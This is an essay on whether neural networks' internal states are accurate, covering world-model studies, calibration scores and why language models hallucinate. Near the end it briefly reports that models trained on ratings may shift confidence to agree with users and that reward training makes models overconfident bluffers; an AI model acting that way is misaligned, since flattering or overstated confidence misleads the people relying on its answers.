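Cummins introduced the term "target" in a 1996 book. Millikan, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, explains it using Cummins's main example, a chess program. During a game, the program builds an internal structure that matches one possible arrangement of the pieces. The structure's target is the current position, which it is supposed to represent. If the structure has the white queen on the wrong square, it still matches some position perfectly, but not the one on the board. For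 Cummins, an error is this kind of mismatch between a structure and its target. A structure without a target can't be wrong, because it always matches something.

In the driving case, the activations encode 12 metres and the obstacle is 10 metres away. If the 10 metres are measured from the front bumper and the camera sits 2 metres behind it, the activations give the correct distance from the camera but overstate the distance from the bumper by 2 metres. Timing can produce the same discrepancy. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 2 metres in a fifth of a second, so 12 metres may be correct when the camera takes the picture but wrong by the time the brakes respond.

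We would look at the later layers to find out whether the target is the distance from the camera or the distance from the bumper. If they subtract 2 metres before setting the braking, they need the distance from the camera, which the activations supply. If they set the braking directly from the encoded distance, they need the distance from the bumper, and the car will stop too late.

Millikan thinks Cummins should have given use a larger role. On Cummins's account, use determines only the target, and a representation's content depends only on what it matches. But a representation can easily match many things, and without a rule for reading it, a list of activations could stand for 12 feet as easily as for 12 metres. She thinks the rule comes from the part of the system that reads the representation, and that evolution or learning has adapted this part to read it in a certain way.

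This seems right for networks, since the scale of a layer's activations means nothing apart from the weights applied to them. But appealing to use could let us explain errors away. If the later layers brake on one frame as if the obstacle were 10 metres away, someone could say that the activations meant 10 metres all along. We can avoid this by working out the rule from many frames. If the same activations normally lead to braking for an obstacle at 12 metres, they represent 12 metres here too, and they are wrong if the obstacle is at 10.

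### How a loss function decides which errors count

Even with a fixed target, we need a measure of error, and during training the loss provides one. Suppose engineers train a network to output the distance to an obstacle, and some foggy images are identical whether the obstacle is 8, 10 or 18 metres away, with each distance equally likely. The network has to give the same reading for all of them. The table shows the average penalty for three possible readings under three losses. In the last loss, the penalty is 1 per metre if the reading is too short and 3 per metre if it is too long, because overestimating the distance can cause a crash.

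| Reading | Squared error | Size of error | Triple penalty for too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 34.7 | 4.0 | **4.0** |
| 10 m | 22.7 | **3.3** | 4.7 |
| 12 m | **18.7** | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Squared error favours the mean of the three distances, absolute error favours the median, and the lopsided loss favours the shortest distance. So if the network's reading is 12 metres and the obstacle turns out to be 10 metres away, the network may have learned exactly what its loss rewarded. The reading is still 2 metres out, but that doesn't show that training failed.

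Encoding some differences can also do little to reduce a network's loss. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a network that predicted moves in Othello and trained it further to output the whole board. The boards it produced often had discs of the wrong colour, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real boards. The original training had only taught the network to predict moves, so confusing two boards with the same legal moves would have barely increased its loss. This doesn't contradict the success of probes on Othello boards, because a probe doesn't show what a network uses when it learns a new task.

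Some researchers accept this kind of selective accuracy. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. That is a sensible aim for an engineer, but it leaves open what we can infer about a network's states from how well it serves its purpose.

### The argument from success

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Many people find it natural to argue similarly about neural networks. A network can classify images it has never seen, or predict the shapes of new proteins, which would be an amazing coincidence if nothing inside it corresponded to what it gets right.

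Let $S$ mean that a network predicts new cases well, and $A$ that its internal states correspond roughly to the relevant part of the world. The argument is then

$$P(S \mid A)\ \text{is high}, \qquad P(S \mid \text{not } A)\ \text{is low}, \qquad \text{so } P(A \mid S)\ \text{is high}$$

As it stands, this argument is invalid. If hardly any networks have accurate states, most of the successful ones could still have succeeded by luck. *Explaining AI's successes* (Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, 2026) defends a version that also takes into account how often AI systems in science succeed. For example, suppose half of them succeed, and that a network succeeds 90% of the time if it has accurate states and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Then half of all networks have accurate states, and so do 90% of the successful ones. But if networks without accurate states succeed 30% of the time, only 60% of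 the successful networks have accurate states, and if they succeed 45% of the time, only 20% do. So the argument depends heavily on how likely a network is to succeed without accurate states.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel now argue only that success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were also about something. In Cummins's terms, a quasi-representation is roughly a match without a target. This weaker conclusion makes their argument easier to accept, but it also means we can't use the argument to tell whether a state is accurate about its target.

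### Whether success on new cases is surprising

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, object that most of a network's success would not need a miracle even if its representations were inaccurate. Philosophers of science distinguish between predicting a fact and accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit it. Einstein's theory of gravity impressed people because it predicted that the sun bends starlight, a result he had not designed it to give. Pizzochero and Ratti think that a network's correct answers are mostly accommodations, even on new inputs, because training selected the network to fit the patterns those inputs contain.

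A network trained to detect cancer in small images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital had an AUROC of 0.98 on new slides from that hospital. On 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently, its AUROC was 0.94. The distance between each image from the second hospital and its ten nearest training images was then measured in the network's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for the others. So the network did best on images that resembled its training images, at least as the network encodes them. A very unusual image would also get a low distance if the network encoded it as similar to them.

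Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that training explains the success, so no miracle is left over. I doubt—

a defender of the argument might reply—that training explains the right thing. Suppose a locksmith tries a hundred keys and keeps the one that opens the door. The search explains how the locksmith came to have a key that works, but the key works because its shape fits the lock. Similarly, training explains how we got a successful network, and we can still ask what it is about this network that makes it succeed.

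The reply is a good one, but it doesn't show which feature of the images the network represents accurately. At the first hospital, a network that relied on quirks of the staining might do as well as one that relied on the cancer. The good results at the second hospital count against reliance on the staining, since the staining had changed. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that correct answers under changed conditions are evidence that the network has found the right patterns. So what has changed since training should matter more to both sides than whether an input is new.

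### Taxi routes through Manhattan

If success requires accurate states, few networks should succeed without them. A toy example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how easy some kinds of success can be. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which can hold 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it contains no information about the board.

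The main experiment used routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example contained a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One network was trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the streets' lengths, and one on random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

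The researchers then tested whether the networks' outputs were consistent with each other. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns are legal from then on. The three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where a perfect map would score 1. The researchers also drew a map from the third network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors alone would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

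Detours made many of the first network's routes invalid. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. Detours affected the network trained on random walks much less, and 51% of its routes were valid even when the researchers changed three quarters of the turns.

However, a strange map drawn from a network's routes doesn't show that the network contains a strange map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random walks. They could identify the current intersection from its activations at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection near its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases,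 the network then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. They could also usually recover which intersection each street leads to.

This network has a good map but sometimes represents the taxi's position on it poorly. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the current position weakens, and signals for other intersections interfere with it. The network then gives a turn that would be legal at another intersection. In Cummins's terms, the activations match a real intersection but not their target, which is the intersection where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the score for fitting together rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of long routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The improvement supports their diagnosis, though 0.69 is still well short of 1.

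They also found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar activations. If the network confuses two of these intersections, its next turn will still be legal, so the easiest confusions to make are often the ones that add least to the loss.

The defence doesn't extend to the other two networks. By the same test, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections from these networks' activations. A simpler probe in the original experiment had recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time for both, so perhaps their maps are not quite as bad as these figures suggest. But the networks also did badly on streets and failed almost completely on detours. The network that is best at finding shortest routes therefore seems to have a poor map, and the argument from success implies that this should be rare.

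### Orbits without a law of gravity

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues tested a network on physics. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained the network to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Then they trained it further on examples of the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

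$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the forces the network predicted. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five formulas were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

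This is good evidence that the network did not contain a general law of force that it could apply to a new task, but weaker evidence that it was wrong about orbits. A light planet and a heavy one on the same path round the sun move in almost exactly the same way, so encoding a planet's mass would do little to help a network that only has to predict positions. Without the mass, nobody could calculate the force. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits very accurately decades before Newton explained them, and we wouldn't call Kepler's ellipses inaccurate because they contain no forces. The network may likewise represent positions accurately without representing forces, so its success at predicting positions doesn't show that it understands forces.

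Perhaps we should expect some networks to predict well without representing the world accurately. Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first, and that there is little pressure to unify them once the predictions are good enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that networks generalise to the extent that they pick up structure in the world, but they also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

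### What competence at many goals requires

The taxi networks had one kind of goal, and the orbit network had one thing to predict. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a system needs something like an accurate model to succeed at many different goals. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent's goals consist of up to $n$ steps in order, such as reaching one state and then another, or offer a choice between such sequences.

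The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success only has to be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so with $\delta = 0.5$ it must do at least half as well as an ideal agent. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ for which

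$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent choices that depend on $P$. Suppose a robot can open a stiff door on 70% of attempts. We let it choose between opening the door at most $k$ times in 100 attempts and opening it more than $k$ times. A competent robot should choose "more than $k$" if $k$ is 20 and "at most $k$" if $k$ is 95. It will switch when $k$ is near 70, which gives us the probability.

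For an event with probability 0.5, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ and goals of up to 101 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. The bound gets tighter as the goals get longer. But for an event with probability 0.01, the same agent's error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself. So an agent can be competent by this standard and still be badly wrong about rare events. For example, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a self-driving car that meets the standard has an accurate estimate of how likely a child is to run out from behind a parked van.

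Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals only concern the very next state. They construct an agent that is optimal at all such goals whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. This fits the taxi results fairly well, because predicting a legal next turn is easy without a good map, and the networks with poor maps performed badly when detours required more than that. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though it failed completely at some of them.

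The theorem makes the argument from success much stronger for one class of systems, but it is about an agent's choices rather than its activations. It would apply even to an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation, although no entry in the table would represent a probability. This is close to Duede's suggestion that a network as a whole may represent its subject even if its parts do not. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. Their proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which a car doesn't. Judging by its title, a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents with a limited view.

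### Whether usefulness is a better standard

If training rewards only what works, someone might think we should ask whether a network's states are useful instead of whether they are accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues similarly that natural selection favours perception that tracks what is good for an animal over perception that shows the world as it is.

For example, suppose pools contain between 0 and 100 units of water, and all amounts are equally common. A pool with 50 units gives the highest payoff, 50, and the payoff falls evenly to zero at 0 and 100 units. An animal can see each pool only as light or dark. If pools with more than 50 units look dark, dark and light pools both have an average payoff of 25, so the colours don't help the animal choose. If pools with 25 to 75 units look dark, the average payoff is 37.5 for dark pools and 12.5 for light ones. An animal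 that sees pools the second way will do much better, although pools with 10 and 90 units look the same to it. In simulations based on examples like this, Hoffman and his colleagues found that animals with the second kind of perception could drive those with the first to extinction.

But we could also say that the second animal's perception is accurate about a different target. "Dark" reliably indicates a good amount of water, so the animal need not be wrong about anything. The example shows that selection can favour accuracy about payoffs over accuracy about amounts.

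The example also has only one goal. Suppose the animal sometimes needs to find a large pool to bathe in. Light and dark pools contain the same average amount, 50 units, so the signal that worked for drinking is useless for bathing. To serve both goals, the animal could use four colours, one for each quarter of the scale, which would show which of two differently coloured pools has more water. In *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues found this effect in evolutionary simulations, where the difference between the most useful perception and veridical perception disappeared as they added independent goals.

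This resembles the theorem about agents in that a variety of goals makes accuracy necessary. Berke and colleagues assume, however, that perception stays the same when the goal changes. That is plausible for human vision, since a stick looks the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it. It may be false of a network that receives an instruction together with an image, like the one that moves a robot arm. If its activations encode only what the current instruction requires, adding goals would not create the same need for accuracy.

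Perception can also guide action and still be judged by its accuracy. The philosopher Bence Nanay argues in *Between Perception and Action* (2013) that the states that guide our actions represent the properties of things that matter for those actions. If you pick up an empty milk carton that you take to be full, you prepare for too much weight and your hand flies up. The state that guided your hand was for lifting the carton, and it misrepresented the carton's weight.

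Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) apply a practical standard to both brains and networks in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. Very different networks often develop similar representations. Bosch and colleagues think that systems share structure only where they face the same demands, such as similar inputs, tasks and limits on energy, whereas some researchers have concluded that all good systems are converging on the one correct way to represent reality. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, and neither their vision nor ours should be judged by how closely it matches the other.

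Proponents of the view that systems differ because they face different demands point to evidence that the differences are systematic. For example, many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. This counts against the view that every difference is just noise around a single ideal. Some of their evidence is less helpful, because networks with the same design, data and task can also end up different if they start from different random weights, and a difference in demands can't explain that.

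Bosch and colleagues prefer to judge a representation by its usefulness rather than by whether it matches a reality independent of the observer. Their example of a hunting tiger seems to fit a standard of accuracy just as well. The tiger doesn't need to know where every particle is, but it will go hungry if it is wrong about where its prey is. The hypothesis does support the claim that different systems have different targets, and a bee and a person can each be accurate about their own.

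### Where the two standards disagree

The taxi networks are a real case in which the more useful network has the less accurate map. A passenger in a hurry should prefer the network trained on shortest routes, since the one trained on random walks tends to wander and overshoot its destination. But the network trained on random walks has by far the better map. The ranking by usefulness reverses as soon as roads start to close, although neither network nor the accuracy of its map has changed. The difference in accuracy helps explain the reversal.

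Finding the disagreement inside a single network can be harder. Suppose a car always brakes as if obstacles were a fifth closer than they are. At 10 metres it brakes as it should for 8, and it never hits anything. The network may encode the distance wrongly, or it may encode it correctly and add a safety margin afterwards. Either way, it avoids collisions equally well and is equally useful for braking. A probe trained on true distances might not distinguish these cases either, because it would learn to correct for a constant scaling error.

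Suppose a car's neural network brakes as if an object 10 metres away were only 8 metres away. It may have encoded the wrong distance, or it may have encoded the right distance and braked cautiously. A second use of the same activations could show which. Suppose the network also displays the distance to the driver, using layers that engineers trained separately to read the activations that control the brakes, on the same scale the braking layers use. If the screen shows 8 metres, the encoded distance is wrong and the braking follows from it. If the screen shows 10, the encoded distance is right and the braking layers add the caution.

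## Scoring degrees of confidence by accuracy and calibration

The driving network also gives a probability of 0.8 that a pedestrian is ahead. If we write 1 when a pedestrian is there and 0 when there isn't one, we can measure the error as the distance between 0.8 and the right value, though not in metres. A scoring rule turns this distance into a penalty.

### Two scoring rules

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. If $x$ is the probability and $v$ is the truth value, 1 or 0, the Brier score is

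$$(v-x)^2$$

If a network gives a probability of 0.8 that a pedestrian is present, its Brier score is 0.04 if one is and 0.64 if not, where lower is better. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same output scores about 0.22 if a pedestrian is present and 1.61 if not. The logarithmic score has no upper limit and can be extremely large when a network gives the actual outcome a probability near zero, whereas the Brier score for a single output never exceeds 1.

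Both rules reward a forecaster for reporting the probability it actually has. Suppose the probability of a pedestrian is $p$ and the forecaster reports $x$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $x = p$, so reporting $p$ minimizes the expected penalty. If $p$ is 0.8, a report of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.16, a report of 0.9 has 0.17 and a report of 1 has 0.20. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

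Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between $x$ and the truth value, a forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.8 expects to lose 0.32 by saying 0.8 but only 0.20 by saying 1, so the rule rewards exaggerated confidence.

Engineers usually use the logarithmic score, which they call log loss, to train networks that output probabilities. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 images that the network can't tell apart, and 800 of them show a pedestrian. The network's average loss on them is lowest if it outputs 0.8 for all of them. So training on log loss pushes outputs towards the frequencies in the training set, even if no one was aiming for calibration. But a network large enough to memorise each image can lower its loss further by outputting nearly 1 for those with a pedestrian and nearly 0 for the rest, and it may then be far too confident about new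 images.

### Ten images

Suppose five of ten images show a pedestrian. A network gives a pedestrian probability of 0.8 to five images, four of which show one, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which does. Its average Brier score is 0.16. The table compares this network with others that sort the images into the same two groups but give more extreme probabilities, and with one that outputs 0.5 for every image.

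| Outputs | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The middle columns come from a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. If the network gives probability $x_k$ to a group of $n_k$ images, a fraction $f_k$ of which show a pedestrian, and $f$ is the fraction among all $N$ images, then

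$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (x_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

The last term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all four networks. Resolution measures how far the frequency in each group is from the overall frequency. Here the difference is 0.3 for both groups, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The network with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 is off by 0.1 in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01 and its score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

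The network that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it has the worst Brier score of the four and would be useless in a car. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) similarly point out that a language model that reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have no calibration error. Calibration is therefore different from accuracy, and it is also much easier to repair. An engineer can replace every 0.9 with 0.8 without changing the network, but improving resolution requires the network to distinguish images that it now treats alike.

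The two proper scores rank the two networks differently. The network with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 beats the one that always outputs 0.5 on the Brier score, but loses badly on the logarithmic score because it twice gives the truth a probability of only 0.01. Choosing between the scores requires deciding how bad it is to be nearly certain of a falsehood, just as scoring distance estimates requires deciding how much worse it is to overestimate than to underestimate.

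All of these scores measure degrees of accuracy, but they differ in kind from an error in metres. A reading of 12 metres is close to the obstacle's actual distance of 10 metres, whereas a probability of 0.8 is close to 1, the truth value of the proposition that a pedestrian is ahead. The scores grade confidence in a proposition, and they need that proposition to be simply true or false. Graded confidence therefore doesn't help someone who wants to replace truth with a standard such as structural accuracy.

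### Whether accuracy requires coherence

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition A and 0.6 in not-A. The traditional argument against these credences uses bets. If credences are fair prices, this person will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1, so the person loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences avoids every sure loss of this kind if and only if some probability measure agrees with all of them.

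Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to test and train language models. The penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, which is 10 cents for credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. Researchers can calculate it without knowing whether A is true. But it isn't obvious why a guaranteed loss in imaginary bets should count as an epistemic fault.

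In 1998 the American philosopher James Joyce argued for coherence from accuracy alone. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have a total Brier score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.50 either way. So anyone with the first pair can work out, without any evidence about A, that the second pair is closer to the truth. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent set whatever the facts are, and that no coherent set has this defect. Later proofs covered a wide class of proper scores.

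The main objection is that the result depends on the choice of scoring rule. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out in 2002 that the result fails if we measure inaccuracy by plain distance, which is a reasonable way to measure how far off a number is. Credences of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation are then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 away from the truth in total, and so are credences of 0.5 in both.

A defender can reply that plain distance is improper, since it penalises a person for reporting 0.8 honestly. But this is a defect only if 0.8 in A and 0.2 in not-A can be the right credences to have, which is close to what Joyce set out to prove. Perhaps we can show separately that they can be right. If someone knows that a machine produces A in 80% of its runs, 0.8 seems clearly right, and a measure that gives this person a better expected score for being certain of A seems clearly wrong. This reply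 is fairly good, but the argument then rests partly on a view about evidence rather than on accuracy alone.

Joyce's argument also gives no method for repairing incoherent credences. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, and knows that A has a 60% chance. They should keep 0.6 in A and lower their credence in not-A to 0.4. But if A turns out false, their total squared error will be 0.72, up from 0.52 with the original credences. Among pairs that add up to 1, only those very near 0.5 and 0.5 have a lower error than the original pair whether A is true or false.

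### Why a calibrated language model states some falsehoods

For a language model that generates text, calibration can conflict with truth. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider claims such as a report that a particular woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday. Many claims like this appear only once in the training text and follow from no general rule, and future text will contain more of them. A model that predicts text well has to give some probability to unseen claims of this kind, but it cannot distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones. When it generates text from its own predictions, it will therefore produce some false claims.

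The theorem gives a lower limit on how often. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$H \;\ge\; M - C - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the rate at which the model generates false claims of this type, and $n$ is the number of training documents. $M$ is the number of claims that appear exactly once in training, divided by $n$, a standard estimate of the share of future text that will consist of claims missing from the training text. $C$ is the model's miscalibration, and $s$ is a number such that there is at most one true claim for every $e^{s}$ false ones.

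For example, suppose there are a million documents, $M$ is 0.2, $C$ is 0.05, and there are 100,000 false claims for every true one. Then, with 99% probability, at least 14% of what the model generates is false.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, that each contains at most one claim of this type, and that none contains a falsehood. These assumptions mostly make the model's task easier, so the result would be less interesting without them. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the claims are arbitrary, meaning that after training, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true and is expected to turn up equally often. If people's lunches followed patterns, a model could learn the patterns and invent fewer lunches. A looser version of the theorem allows some regularity. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that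 without the assumption about how often unseen claims turn up, the error term grows with the number of documents, and for a large enough corpus the limit no longer constrains the model.

The theorem also does not explain mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented book titles, since most real titles appear many times.

Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They call a model calibrated if the claims it generates with a probability of one in a million each make up, on average, one millionth of real text. This compares the model's probabilities with how often people write something, whereas calibration in the driving case compares confidence with how often something is true. A model that only repeats random training documents never states a falsehood, but it gives no probability to new claims, which make up a fifth of future text if $M$ is 0.2. Its miscalibration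 is therefore about 0.2, which brings the limit down to about zero.

So the theorem doesn't imply that a thinker with well-calibrated credences must believe falsehoods. A model could generate the story about the sandwich, call it almost certainly false when asked, and be calibrated in both senses.

A follow-up, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". It begins by comparing generation with classification. If we use a model's probabilities to sort valid statements from errors, its error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to the limit

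$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; m - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - c$$

with 99% probability, where $m$ is the fraction of the $N$ training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $c$ is a weaker measure of miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. If $m$ is 20% and $c$ is zero, the limit is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million.

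Kalai and colleagues also explain why $c$ should be small after training on log loss. If the model assigned too much or too little total probability to its more probable answers, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, so no such improvement is possible once the model has reached a minimum. A model can move away from that minimum, however. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind are inevitable only for base models, which have been through the main phase of training on text but not the later phases.

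*Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames the persistence of errors in finished models partly on tests. It examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scored better on average than admitting uncertainty. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting 9 points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - 9(1-p)$ points, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. This removes the incentive to bluff, but it reveals only whether the model's confidence is above 0.9. A proper score would reward the model for reporting its exact confidence.

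### Calibration before and after later training

Measurements consistently show that the later phases of training usually make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The table compares each base model with the finished version in its usual chat format.

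| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

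Every model answered more questions correctly after the later training but had a worse Brier score. The smaller Gemma model's score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning everything a probability of 0.5. A model that is always certain and right 58% of the time has a calibration error of 0.42.

Most of the damage came from the training, and the chat format added a little more. The format also affected the model's confidence when the researchers asked for it directly. They showed a model a question and an answer, presenting the answer as either the model's own message or the user's. Depending on how they asked, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on who gave it, so at least one of the two confidence levels can't be a good estimate of its truth.

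Part of the explanation lies in what the later training rewards. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the model earns one point for a right answer. If it gives A with probability $x$, it expects

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

points, which is highest when $x$ is 1. This is the plain-distance rule again, since the expected distance from the truth value is 1 minus this number. Training on log loss would leave the model at 0.6, and a reward for right answers pushes it towards certainty.

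Experiments fit this account. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared further training on example answers, which uses log loss, with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while training on examples gave much better calibration. Nearly all answers sampled from the base models also came with high confidence, so reinforcement learning had few cautious answers to reward. In mathematics, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 even in its starting models, and rewarding correct solutions made the overconfidence worse.

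Poor calibration also has social causes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions that models trained on people's ratings may adjust their confidence to agree with the user. It also argues that developers have let calibration decline because they generally don't measure it.

### Confidence in a meaning

A multiple-choice answer is one letter, so its probability is easy to read. In ordinary text, a model can express the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one of these strings is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer.

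In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where that answer makes up 70% of the samples, and likewise for other levels of confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were far less accurate.

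It is not obvious why predicting tokens should have this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of a certain simple type would lower its log loss. For example, suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence. If we treat each question as a choice between the favoured answer and everything else, lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce its average log loss on those questions from about 0.696 to 0.673.

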